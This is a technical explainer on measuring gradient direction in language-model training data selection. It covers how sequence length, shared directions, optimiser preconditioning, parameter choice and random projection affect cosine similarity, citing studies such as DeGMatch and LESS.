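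To choose data for future training, a researcher needs to know whether an example is relevant and whether the model has yet to learn it. The gradient's direction shows relevance. Its raw norm partly reflects whether the model has yet to learn the example, but it also depends on length, noise and errors in the data. In reinforcement learning, the success rate is a clean substitute for the norm, but supervised training on text has no equally good one. The model's loss is the obvious candidate, but when Panigrahi and colleagues used LLaMA-1B's loss on each teacher's solutions to predict how well the model would learn from them, the correlation was only 0.44.

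## Do length and token frequency still affect the cosine?

Cosine similarity cancels any factor that multiplies a whole gradient, but sequence length also changes the gradient's direction, because the average over a long sequence contains less noise than the average over a short one. Token frequency affects the direction too, because a few badly predicted tokens can outweigh all the others in the sum.

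### A component that all sequences share

The token-noise model needs one addition to show the effect of length. Split the sequence component into a part $c$ that all sequences in a population have in common and a part $o$ that depends on what the sequence is about:

$$g = c + o + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t.$$

Let $c$ and $o$ be perpendicular, each with a squared norm of 0.5, and let the token noise have variance 100 as before. Two unrelated sequences have only $c$ in common, so their expected dot product is 0.5. Two sequences with the same content also share $o$, which brings it to 1. Every gradient has an expected squared norm of $1 + 100/T$. For two sequences of equal length, the cosines are therefore about

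$$\frac{0.5}{1+100/T}\;\text{(unrelated)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+100/T}\;\text{(same content)}.$$

| Tokens in each sequence | Unrelated | Same content | Same content, after subtracting $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In an example with hypothetical numbers, an unrelated pair of 1,000 tokens has a cosine of 0.45, five times the cosine of a matching pair of 10 tokens.

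Researchers usually compare one target with candidates of many lengths. If the target has 100 tokens, an unrelated candidate of 1,000 tokens has a cosine of 0.34 with it, while a matching candidate of 10 tokens has 0.21. The matching candidate would need about 30 tokens to reach 0.34. Unrelated text scores higher than a true match only when both noise and $c$ are present. Without $c$, unrelated candidates would have an expected cosine of zero at every length, so noise would lower the cosines of true matches but would not put unrelated text above them.

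Under mean reduction, the expected dot product does not depend on length, so on average the dot product ranks the matching candidate first. Xia and colleagues nevertheless found that it favoured short answers. Chance alignment between the noise and the target could explain this, but only if the noise is concentrated in few directions. In a 10-token candidate, noise spread evenly over 10,000 dimensions would typically change the dot product with a target of norm 1 by 0.03, while noise spread evenly over 10 dimensions would change it by 1.

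Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that long answers are padded with easy tokens. If so, the sequence component may also be larger in short answers, contrary to the model's assumption. Opening tokens could have a similar effect, because they have large gradients and mean reduction gives the first token a tenth of the total weight in a 10-token answer but only a thousandth in a 1,000-token one. A short answer that opens like the target would then score well. The published comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

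Kim and colleagues correct for the noise when comparing whole datasets. They divide the average cosine between two sets by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines between different examples within each set. If every gradient is a common signal for its set plus independent noise, this recovers the cosine between the two signals. In the illustration, two unrelated sets of 10-token sequences have a cosine of 0.045 between them and 0.09 within each, so the corrected cosine is 0.5. For 1,000 tokens, the cosines are 0.45 and 0.91, which also give 0.5. The correction removes the effect of length but not the shared component, and it doesn't work for a single candidate because it needs several examples of the same kind.

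### Shared directions in long solutions

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeGMatch*, measured how large the shared component is in practice. They were selecting training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from about 94,000 mathematical solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length. They compared these solutions with two kinds of shorter text, using mean reduction throughout, and computed how much of the gradients' squared norm lay along the average gradient:

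| Text | Median tokens in the response | Share along the average gradient | Mean cosine with the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuning examples | 33 | 1.6% | -0.02 |
| Short mathematical solutions | 159 | 10.0% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 solutions | 4,826 | 43.8% | 0.71 |

Because the three sets differ in content as well as length, the researchers also truncated up to 2,000 of the long solutions at several lengths. The share along the average gradient was 3% at 256 tokens, 17% at 1,024, 42% at 4,096 and 46% for the full text.

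The token-noise model fits these figures fairly well if there is much more noise than in the illustration. When the noise matches the sequence component at 3,900 tokens, instead of the illustration's 100, and the shared part makes up 82% of the component's squared norm, the model gives 5%, 17%, 42% and 45%. This is a weak test because two numbers were fitted to only four measurements. Cutting a solution also removes its later stages, which may resemble each other more than the openings do. But the results agree with Kim and colleagues' finding that unrelated sets of short answers have an average cosine close to zero.

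A strong shared direction can make a ranking almost independent of its target. Lee and colleagues tested this using solutions to 50 past problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, as the targets. They narrowed the pool to 30,000 candidates whose problems resembled the AIME problems, and ranked each candidate by its average cosine with its five closest targets. Then they replaced each target with a solution that had a similar length and loss but came from a problem outside the 30,000.

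The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the original. Some agreement is to be expected, since the substitutes were also mathematical solutions by DeepSeek-R1. However, the correlation was only 0.58 when the substitutes were chosen at random, so matching length and loss accounted for much of the agreement.

Subtracting the average gradient from every candidate and target (centring) did not help, and the correlation afterwards was 0.87. The researchers then found the principal components of the centred gradients, the directions along which those gradients vary most. The top 50 accounted for 87% of the variance. Removing those 50 as well cut the correlation to 0.28, while removing 50 random directions or the next 50 components left it at about 0.87.

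Centring doesn't fully remove a shared direction if examples contain different amounts of it. Suppose two candidates have values of 0.3 and 1.1 along the direction, and the average is 0.7. After centring, their values are -0.4 and +0.4, so the direction still influences every comparison. The leading components in DeGMatch look like such directions. Candidates' positions along the first component had a correlation of 0.86 with gradient norm, and their positions along the second had a correlation of 0.66 with length, ignoring the sign.

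Removing components would be useless if it lowered the correlation with the substitutes' ranking only by scrambling the scores. To check, the researchers divided the targets for five mathematics tests into groups of ten, ranked the same candidates by each group, and tried to identify each group's test from its ranking. They were right 56% of the time with raw gradients, 57% after centring, and 71% after also removing the 50 components. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the remaining directions carry information about the target.

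### Does this select better training data?

The full method, DeGMatch, first restricts the pool to candidates with relevant problems. It then removes the average gradient and the 50 components, computes the directional score described above, and multiplies it by a magnitude. This magnitude is the norm of the part of the cleaned candidate gradient that lies in the space spanned by the cleaned target gradients, so the size of a candidate's gradient counts only in directions within that space.

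Including magnitude in the final score brings back much of the dependence on length. Cleaning reduced the directional score's correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.34, but the final score's correlation is 0.69.

The magnitude has a correlation of 0.85 with length, whereas longer examples in the instruction data had smaller gradients. Even the raw norms rise with length here. The longest 10,000 solutions have a median norm of 42, compared with 32 for a random 10,000, and a median loss per token of 1.77, compared with 1.15. Length can increase the mean-reduced norm when noise has largely averaged out or when long text is much harder to predict.

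Lee and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 solutions chosen in different ways and averaged its scores on eight mathematics tests:

| Training data | Tokens, millions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 55.0 |
| LESS | 71 | 57.0 |
| Longest solutions | 142 | 58.7 |
| Longest solutions to relevant problems | 115 | 59.1 |
| DeGMatch | 87 | 60.7 |
| All 93,000 solutions, with different training settings | 561 | 58.8 |

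LESS, which relies on cosine similarity, did worse than taking the longest solutions. DeGMatch did best with far fewer tokens. Among the selection methods compared, it also came first or tied for first on two science and two programming tests, and it had the best average for two of three smaller models.

The contribution of the cleaned directions is less certain. In a smaller experiment, the researchers chose 3,000 solutions from the same relevant candidates and averaged the scores on four competition tests. Selecting by raw direction scored 44.9, centring raised this to 45.3, and removing the components raised it to 45.9. Magnitude alone scored 44.7, and the combination scored 46.5. Cleaning the directions changed the ranking drastically but improved the trained model by about one point.

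A gap of one point could easily be noise. The researchers trained with a single random seed, and sampling answers alone gives a standard error of about one point on each AIME test. One variant of the score divides the magnitude by the square root of the length. Another removes the fitted effect of length, which amounts to dividing by length to the power of 0.54. These two variants should select nearly the same solutions, but the trained models averaged 32.1 and 34.6 on three AIME tests, so a difference of less than 2.5 points should not be used to choose between methods.

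To get a better idea of where the gains came from, the researchers also trained on 3,000 other solutions drawn at random from the relevant candidates, with almost the same length distribution as DeGMatch's selection. This gave an average of 33.7 on the three AIME tests, compared with 30.0 for a random selection from the whole pool and 34.8 for DeGMatch. Relevant problems and longer solutions alone therefore accounted for about three quarters of DeGMatch's improvement over random selection.

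### A few tokens can set the direction

A sequence gradient's direction depends on the relative sizes of its token gradients. The forum post *Language model gradients sensitive to target value/length* gives a small example, in which T5-small, an early language model, has to complete "I like to eat" with "pizza". The gradients with and without a full stop after "pizza" had a cosine of 0.46, whereas identical gradients would have a cosine of 1.0.

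The answer has very few tokens, so adding a full stop makes a large difference to the average. It also changes what the model should do after "pizza" from ending the answer to writing a full stop. The first version's gradient raises the probability of ending there and the second's lowers it, so the two gradients partly oppose each other even though the answers mean the same thing.

In a long document, the problem is often that the relevant tokens have almost no weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show this by comparing cross-entropy with another loss, the negative log-odds $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Differentiating both gives

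$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point the same way for a single token, but not when summed over tokens, because cross-entropy weights each token's log-odds gradient by $1-p$. At the logits, the log-odds gradient has a norm between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$ however well the model predicts the token, so the log-odds loss has roughly the same effect as dividing each token gradient by its norm, as HAIF does.

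The weighting matters when a model has learned a fact well. The model then confidently predicts the word that states the fact, while the incidental wording around it remains hard to predict and dominates the document's gradient. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. They then used attribution methods to find the documents that taught each fact. To make the task harder, they added documents that imitated the form of the question but were about other functions.

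With 50 facts and 50 documents for each, they ranked documents by the dot product and measured what share of the correct 50 appeared in the top 50. The average was 1% with cross-entropy over all tokens, 30% when they kept only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, 35% with log-odds over all tokens, and 100% with both changes. The data was artificial, and a keyword search also did well on it because each function had a unique name. In retraining tests on an existing fact-tracing benchmark, log-odds gradients also improved results for all three methods tried, by up to 4.9 times.

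These scores are dot products, but cosine similarity would not correct a document gradient whose direction comes from the wrong tokens. Keeping only the top ten token scores could also rank long documents higher by chance. Even if every token's score were random, the top ten of 1,000 would average over 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the top ten of 20 would average only about 0.8.

### Shared words

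Which words two texts have in common also affects the angle between their gradients. A row of the input embedding table gets a gradient only if its token occurs in the text, so Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, write the dot product for this table as a sum over the words in both texts:

$$\sum_{w\,\in\,x\,\cap\,x'} \nabla_{\theta_w}\ell(x)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_w}\ell(x').$$

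Here $\theta_w$ is the row for word $w$. Without shared tokens, this part of the two gradients is exactly perpendicular.

A single shared word can make up most of the sum. One training sentence for a toxic-comment classifier contained both "lazy" and "end". Its score with a test sentence about someone "too lazy to remember anything" was -9.2, of which "lazy" contributed -7.6. Its score with another test sentence was -3.45, of which "end" contributed -3.12. The scores are negative because the training sentence was labeled non-toxic and the test sentences were toxic.

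Sharing a word isn't enough for a high score, because the gradient of the word's embedding row also passes through the rest of the network. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs in which one sentence had to follow from the other. The gradients of the row for "not" had a dot product of 0.34 when both examples used it as a plain negation, but -0.05 when one used it in "not only".

The markers that open and close every input can also reflect similarity between texts that share no words. The dot product on these markers was 1.15 for two examples about finding something annoying or boring, but -0.05 when the second example was instead about learning the piano.

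The researchers checked whether these similarities affected training by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining, and measuring the probability of the correct class. On the toxicity data, removing 10 to 100 examples lowered this probability by an average of 0.100 when the examples were ranked by scores from the embedding table, and by 0.013 when they were ranked by scores from the last layer. A score that combined word overlap with the gradient at the model's output lowered it by 0.067. Shared words therefore cause some of the influence, at least in these small classifiers, so removing them entirely would discard useful information.

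Shared directions were stronger in later layers. In a small news classifier, the average cosine between two examples' gradients was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last. The biases, which are constants the network adds regardless of the input, were the extreme case. Together, the 102 biases accumulated slightly more gradient norm than the other 21,120 parameters outside the embedding table, but they moved only a sixth as far because different examples pushed them in opposite directions. Leaving the biases out of the score made it better at finding influential examples.

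Word frequency affects the cosine because common words occur in almost every pair of texts and rare words in very few. Longer texts also have more words in common, so the effects of length and vocabulary overlap are hard to separate. In the output matrix, the gradients of two texts can align because the model gave the same next word a low probability in both.

Kim and colleagues exclude both token tables from the gradient to prevent vocabulary overlap from producing similarity. This removes only the direct effect. The error passed to the lower layers still contains the correct token's output row, so two answers with the same token push those layers in partly the same direction. Their comparison of answer formats with different symbols is a better safeguard. Gradients from multiple-choice answers labelled A to D still aligned with gradients from answers labelled 1 to 4, which shared tokens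 cannot explain.

### Comparing the corrections

The obvious correction for length is to estimate its effect by regression and subtract it. Lee and colleagues tried this on the directional score and on the gradients themselves, including loss and gradient norm in the regression:

| Correction | Correlation of the score with length | Agreement with the ranking by matched substitutes |
|---|---|---|
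| None | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Linear regression on the score | -0.17 | 0.79 |
| Cubic regression on the score | -0.11 | 0.70 |
| Regression on the gradients | -0.16 | 0.78 |
| Removing the mean and 50 components | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Regression on the gradients, then removing the mean and 50 components | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Regression nearly eliminated the correlation with length, but substitutes from outside the target still produced much the same ranking. Removing components left some correlation with length but made the ranking depend far more on the target. A score can therefore be uncorrelated with length and still be insensitive to the target. Regression can also remove relevant information, because if AIME problems need long solutions, length is part of what makes a candidate relevant.

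Cutting all texts to the same length equalises the amount of averaging, but it discards content. Cutting the DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 256 tokens removed most of the shared direction, but also about 95% of the typical solution. A higher limit keeps more text, but texts shorter than the limit still differ in length. *Spokes* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) selects pretraining documents whose gradient directions are as varied as possible, and cuts each document to 768 tokens before computing its gradient. The median document had about 710 tokens, so the limit left more than half of them uncut.

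The selected documents still averaged 1,482 tokens in full, compared with 1,230 for a random sample. The paper attributes the difference to the natural diversity of the data. The illustration implies the opposite, since short documents have noisier gradients and should look more varied. Something other than token noise, perhaps their content, probably made the longer documents stand out, but truncation at this limit can't establish that.

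Removing components has a different drawback, because the shared directions are part of the real training step and moving along them can lower the target's loss. If most of the solutions teach a model to write long, careful arguments, that may be their main benefit for AIME. In the illustration, half of the dot product between two matching sequences comes from $c$. A score that leaves out $c$ can rank candidates by how well they suit this target, but it no longer estimates how much a candidate helped. DeGMatch uses the cleaned gradients only for selection and then trains with the ordinary ones. Whitening by curvature is less drastic, because it shrinks the dominant directions instead of deleting them.

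Matched controls test whether the score needs correcting. One control replaces the targets with unrelated texts of similar length and loss, which requires only a few more gradients and no retraining. If the ranking barely changes, a high cosine is not evidence of similar content. The equivalent test for a claim about data selection is to train on random examples with the same lengths as the selected ones. Neither test controls for shared vocabulary unless the researcher also matches the words or answer tokens.

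## Does the answer depend on which gradient is taken and in which coordinates?

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different cosines between the gradients of the same two examples. Suppose a network has two parameters and the gradients for two examples are (1, 1) and (1, -1), so their cosine is 0. If we replace the first parameter with a new one that is half as large, and double it wherever the network uses it, the outputs stay the same. But a small change in the new parameter has twice the effect, so its derivative doubles. The gradients become (2, 1) and (2, -1), and their cosine is (4 - 1)/5 = 0.6. If the new parameter is instead twice the old one, its derivative halves and the cosine is -0.6.

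In general, write the old parameters as $\theta = A\phi$ for some invertible matrix $A$. The gradient with respect to the new parameters $\phi$ is $A^\top g$, so the cosine becomes

$$\frac{g^\top M g'}{\sqrt{g^\top M g}\,\sqrt{g'^\top M g'}}, \qquad M = AA^\top.$$

Unless two gradients lie on the same line, a suitable $A$ gives them any cosine strictly between -1 and 1. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve every cosine.

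Ordinary networks have this freedom too. A ReLU unit, a common building block, passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights into the unit and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's outputs, but it halves the derivatives of the incoming weights and doubles those of the outgoing ones.

The choice of parameters affects training as well as the cosine, so the cosine isn't arbitrary. One step of gradient descent on $\phi$ moves $\theta$ by $-\eta M g(z)$ instead of $-\eta\, g(z)$. In the case above, a step on the second example leaves the first example's loss unchanged (to first order) if training uses the old parameters, and lowers it if training uses the new ones with the doubled derivative. Each cosine is correct for its own training procedure, so a researcher who wants to predict what training will do should use the same parameters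 and optimiser as training.

### What Adam does to the angle

Adam keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients, called momentum, and a running average $v$ of their squares. It moves each parameter by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If $v$ is fixed, Adam multiplies each parameter's gradient by a separate factor, which changes the angles between gradients as redefining the parameters does.

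Suppose $\sqrt{v}$ is 2 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. The target's gradient is (1, 1) and the candidate's is (1, -1). The cosine then depends on where the preconditioning goes:

| Preconditioning | Target vector | Candidate vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, -1) | 0 |
| Candidate only | (1, 1) | (0.5, -1) | -0.32 |
| Square root of the factor on both | (0.71, 1) | (0.71, -1) | -0.33 |
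| Full factor on both | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, -1) | -0.60 |

The one-step formula multiplies the target's raw gradient by the step that training takes, so it preconditions only the candidate's gradient, as LESS does. An example with gradient (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.95 with itself here, so the result is not quite a similarity. Splitting the preconditioner between the two vectors, as RelatIF does with the inverse Hessian, gives the same dot product and a symmetric cosine. The last row includes Adam's effect twice.

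LESS computes the whole update that Adam would make, so each candidate's vector includes momentum from earlier training. With the usual settings, the momentum has a weight of 0.9 and the candidate's own gradient a weight of 0.1. Adding the same vector to every candidate shifts all the dot products equally, so their ranking doesn't change. But it changes the cosines unequally, most of all for candidates with small gradients. Normalising these vectors therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of the gradient norm, or of the sequence length that affects it.

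The effect may be small in practice, because the norm of Adam's update still falls quickly with length, which would not happen if momentum dominated. Nikdan and colleagues avoid the problem by separating the momentum from the candidate's contribution, so that the momentum drops out of the first-order score.

To see how much the optimiser matters, Xia and colleagues selected 5% of their pool using plain gradients, the signs of the gradients, and Adam's updates. They trained Llama-2-7B on each selection:

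| Examples selected by | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| Plain gradients | 50.9 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Signs | 49.7 | 54.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| Adam updates | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |

Matching the optimiser gave the best average, but plain gradients were 0.8 points behind and did slightly better on TydiQA. Most of Adam's lead comes from BBH. The comparison has no error bars, but LESS's main scores on this model had standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 points across seeds, so only the BBH gap looks larger than chance.

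Signs did clearly worse. They are a reasonable guess at what Adam does in its first steps, when it has little history to average, but they discard the relative sizes of the derivatives within a gradient. For example, the gradients (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) have a cosine of 0.02, but both have the sign vector (1, 1), so the cosine between their sign vectors is 1.

### Whitening

Influence functions put the inverse Hessian between the two gradients, which removes the dependence on how the parameters are scaled. If $\theta = A\phi$, the gradient becomes $A^\top g$ and the Hessian becomes $A^\top H A$. The influence is then

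$$(A^\top g')^\top (A^\top H A)^{-1} (A^\top g) = g'^\top H^{-1} g,$$

the same as before. The average $F$ of $gg^\top$ over the training set, a form of the Fisher information matrix, changes in the same way and can take the Hessian's place. Multiplying gradients by $F^{-1/2}$ is called whitening, because it gives them the same average squared size in every direction.

For example, suppose a population consists of the gradients (10, 1), (10, -1), (-10, 1) and (-10, -1) in equal numbers. Then $F$ is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1. The gradients (10, 1) and (10, -1) have a raw cosine of 0.98, because the first component outweighs the second. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, -1), with a cosine of 0. Adam does about half of this rescaling, because it divides by the typical size of each component once, whereas whitening effectively divides the product of two gradients by it twice. Splitting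 Adam's factor evenly between the two gradients gives a cosine of 0.82.

A matrix with one row and one column per parameter is far too large to invert for a language model. TRAK, an attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore projects the gradients to a few thousand dimensions first. If $\phi(z)$ now stands for the projected gradient of example $z$, and the matrix $\Phi$ has the projected training gradients as its rows, the core of the score is

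$$\phi(z')^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z).$$

TRAK takes the gradient of the log-odds of the correct answer, not of the loss, and multiplies the score by the probability the model gave to wrong answers on the training example. It also inverts a matrix, which has 67 million entries when the gradients have 8,192 dimensions.

Whitening reduces the weight of shared directions, but it also amplifies the gradients' components in directions where they are tiny and may be mostly noise. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. The constant doesn't change when the parameters are rescaled, so damping brings back some dependence on their scale.

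### Adam's treatment of rare tokens

Adam's factors also change during training, and they can change a lot for a rare token's output parameters. Kar (2026) analyses why in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. The token's logit gets a large push up when the token occurs and tiny pushes down in between. Adam's $v$ jumps at each occurrence and then decays until the next one, so Adam divides the large upward push by a large number and the small downward pushes that follow by smaller and smaller numbers.

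Under plain gradient descent, these pushes cancel once the model is well calibrated. Kar shows that RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, instead settles at a probability below the token's frequency. If the token appears once every $N$ steps and $N$ is large, the ratio of its probability to its frequency is approximately

$$\frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}, \qquad \kappa = N(1-\beta_2),$$

where $\beta_2$ is the weight that $v$ gives to its own previous value. For a token that appears every 100 steps, the ratio is 0.22 if $\beta_2$ is 0.95 and 0.975 if it is 0.999. The learning rate has no effect on it.

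Kar tested this by training a small language model on artificial text with known probabilities. When trained using Adam with $\beta_2$ at 0.95, the model typically assigned rare tokens about 7% of the probability that matched their frequency. With $\beta_2$ at 0.999, it assigned them 94%. Gradient descent with momentum resulted in 80%, and Kar attributes the shortfall to unfinished training. We don't yet know whether large models show the effect. With millions of tokens in a batch, only extremely rare tokens are absent for long enough to be affected, but small fine-tuning batches could affect many more.

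Kar's analysis is relevant to comparing gradients between examples, although Kar did not make that comparison. When the ratio is 0.22, the downward pushes cancel only 22% of the upward one, so the raw gradients still add up to a strong push towards the rare token even though the optimiser has stopped raising its probability.

Treating $v$ as fixed, as Nikdan and colleagues do, can also give too much weight to the parameters of rare tokens. Suppose a rare token's $v$ has decayed to 0.000001 and the new gradient is 1. Dividing the gradient by the old $\sqrt{v}$ gives 1,000. With $\beta_2$ at 0.999, the new gradient raises $v$ to about 0.001, and dividing by the updated $\sqrt{v}$ gives only about 32. LESS avoids this problem because its gradients don't include the output matrix.

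### Which parameters to include

If the gradient consists of several layers laid end to end, the overall cosine is a weighted sum of the layers' cosines:

$$\cos(g,g') = \sum_l \frac{\|g_l\|\,\|g'_l\|}{\|g\|\,\|g'\|}\,\cos(g_l,g'_l).$$

Suppose two gradients each have norm 10 in one layer, where their cosine is 0.1, and norm 1 in another, where their cosine is 0.9. Their cosine over both layers together is 0.11, so the second layer has almost no effect on it, even if that layer is informative.

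The top of a language model is a special case because its output matrix connects a large vocabulary to a much smaller hidden state. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured how much of the gradient at the logits is lost when it passes back through this matrix. Across five families of models, the removed part had 95% to 99% of the original norm. The surviving part is perpendicular to the removed part, so by Pythagoras' theorem it has 14% to 31% of the original norm. This agrees with the cosines of 0.1 to 0.3 that they found between the original gradient and the surviving part. For comparison, a random 4,096-dimensional subspace would keep 18% of the norm of a gradient with 128,000 entries.

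Comparing prediction errors at the logits can give a different answer from comparing gradients in the layers below. If two errors differ only in directions that the output matrix removes, they differ at the logits but produce the same gradient at the hidden state.

Many researchers use gradients of LoRA adapters instead of the full gradient. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$, adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only those two. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to $W$, then, up to a constant, the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$ and the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random, so at first the LoRA gradient is a random projection of $G$. Later it also depends on what the adapters have learned. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the model unchanged but doubles the gradient for $A$ and halves the one for $B$, as in the rescaling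 example. LESS puts adapters only on the attention matrices, which leaves 135 million trainable parameters, or just under 2% of Llama-2-7B.

A choice of coordinates can change any single cosine without necessarily changing which examples are useful. Xia and colleagues used Llama-2-7B's gradients to select data for two other models, and compared this with selection by each model's own gradients. Averaged over three tests, Llama-2-13B scored 54.0 with data selected by Llama-2-7B, 53.1 with data selected by its own gradients, and 51.1 with random data. Mistral-7B scored 59.4 with either selection and 57.1 with random data. Selection by another model's gradients doesn't always help. On TydiQA, Llama-2-7B scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7 with data selected by three small Pythia models, and 52.7 with random data.

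### A test of selected layers against random projection

*Select or Project?* tests whether it is better to keep a few parts of the gradient or to compress all of it. The researchers split the gradient of a 1.2-billion-parameter model into 113 parts, one for each weight matrix. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 988 prompts and responses from the model's fine-tuning data. They then checked whether each paraphrase's gradient had a higher cosine with the gradient of its original than with the gradients of the four other training examples with the most similar wording. In a harder version, the prompt was still a paraphrase, but the model wrote the response.

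| Part of the gradient | Paraphrased response | Model's own response |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| Input embeddings | 99.3% | 23.1% |
| MLP gate matrices, average | 99.2% | 25.6% |
| Attention query matrices, average | 97.6% | 25.5% |
| Attention key matrices, average | 91.6% | 20.8% |
| Attention value matrices, average | 98.0% | 19.8% |
| Best subset found | 99.8% | about 36% |

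Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers found the best subset by repeatedly adding whichever matrix raised the accuracy most. For paraphrased responses, the best subset contained less than 5% of the parameters.

Random projection reproduced the full gradient's cosines almost perfectly, so it also reproduced the full gradient's failures. It does not separate useful parts of the gradient from useless ones. Selecting matrices can do this, but the researchers measured accuracy on the same examples they had used to choose the matrices. With 113 matrices to choose from, some of the rise in accuracy from 22% to 36% probably comes from fitting those examples.

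Scores may be low on the model's own responses because the gradient of text that a model has sampled itself has an expected value of zero, so it is mostly noise. The model's response may also differ so much from the original that the original is no longer the most relevant training example. The task doesn't measure influence, since nobody removed an example and retrained the model.

The paper also reports that selection took about 4 GPU hours and projection took over 900. But its projections kept 1% or 5% of the gradient's dimensions, which is at least 12 million, while most attribution methods keep thousands.

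### How much noise does projection add?

A random projection to $d$ dimensions adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ to the cosine between two nearly perpendicular gradients. Xia and colleagues tried four sizes for LESS, with one training run for each test:

| Dimensions | Typical error in the cosine | Average score on three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 48.4 |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 48.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 49.2 |
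| 8,192 | 0.011 | 49.7 |

All four beat random selection, which averaged 46.0. The steady rise suggests that projection noise does some harm, but differences of half a point between single runs are weak evidence.

The larger the pool, the larger its worst error is likely to be. If the errors of 270,000 unrelated candidates are independent, the largest will be about 4.5 times the typical error, or 0.05 at 8,192 dimensions and 0.14 at 1,024. A search for the few best matches can therefore return candidates whose cosine is high only by chance, while a method that keeps thousands of examples can tolerate some of these. Nikdan and colleagues reduce the typical error to 0.003 by keeping 131,072 dimensions. They use a randomised Hadamard transform, a structured projection that takes no more computation when more dimensions are kept.

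### Which checkpoint?

An example's gradient changes as the model trains. Nikdan and colleagues computed the gradients of 1,000 held-out examples at each of the Llama-2-7B checkpoints from their study of gradient norms, then measured the cosine between the same example's gradients at different checkpoints. The directions changed substantially in the early steps and then quickly settled, and target examples from BBH showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that a short warm-up is both necessary and sufficient for selecting fine-tuning data. They expect much larger shifts over a pretraining run, where selecting data once at the start may not be enough.

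Xia and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they selected data with gradients from the original Llama-2-7B, the average score was 46.2, about the same as with random data. A warm-up on 5% of the pool raised it to 49.3, and a warm-up on the whole pool raised it to 50.5. The version without warm-up also had to use plain gradients, because the original model came without Adam's running averages. That probably explains only a small part of the gap, since plain gradients lowered the score by only 0.8 points after a full warm-up. Gradients from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been instruction-tuned on other data, also gave 46.2, so the warm-up may need to use data from the pool itself.

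Comparing one example's gradients across checkpoints makes sense only within a training run. Two separately trained networks can have the same hidden units in a different order, so parameters at the same position in each may not correspond. Reordering the units preserves the cosines between different examples' gradients within each network, so a researcher can compare those cosines across networks.

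### When is a cosine high?

Random vectors in many dimensions usually have a cosine near zero. Take two random vectors of length 1, and choose the axes so that the first vector points along the first axis. Their cosine is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of the second vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical size of the cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.1 in a hundred and 0.011 in 8,192.

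Real gradients are spread unevenly across dimensions. Nikdan and colleagues projected 200,000 gradients to 8,192 dimensions and approximated them by combinations of randomly chosen ones. With just over 4,096 chosen gradients, the average cosine between a gradient and its approximation exceeded 0.9. Unstructured vectors would give about 0.71, the square root of one half, because half of the dimensions would hold about half of their squared norm.

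This concentration raises the cosines between unrelated examples. Let $\lambda_i$ be the share of the gradients' variance along their $i$-th principal component. For independent gradients of equal norm with an average of zero, the squared cosine averages

$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2.$$

This formula again gives a typical cosine of 0.011 if the variance is spread evenly over 8,192 directions, but 0.14 if it is spread evenly over 50. In the DeGMatch study of long mathematical solutions, 50 components held 87% of the variance even after centring, so by this formula the typical cosine between two unrelated solutions is at least 0.12, positive or negative.

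A cosine of 0.1 would be nine standard deviations from zero for random vectors in 8,192 dimensions, but it would be unremarkable among those solutions. The baseline therefore has to come from real gradients. A researcher can compute cosines for pairs of unrelated examples of the same kind and similar length, using the same checkpoint, layers, preconditioning and projection. If a tenth of these pairs have a cosine at least as high as the pair in question, that pair's cosine is weak evidence that its two examples have anything particular in common.

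## What does gradient direction show about what a network learned from an input?

Researchers use similar gradients as evidence for three different claims. Take a newspaper article about a bridge as the candidate, and a question about the year the bridge opened, together with its answer, as the target:

| Claim | In this example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The article and the question push the weights in similar directions | The cosine between their gradients |
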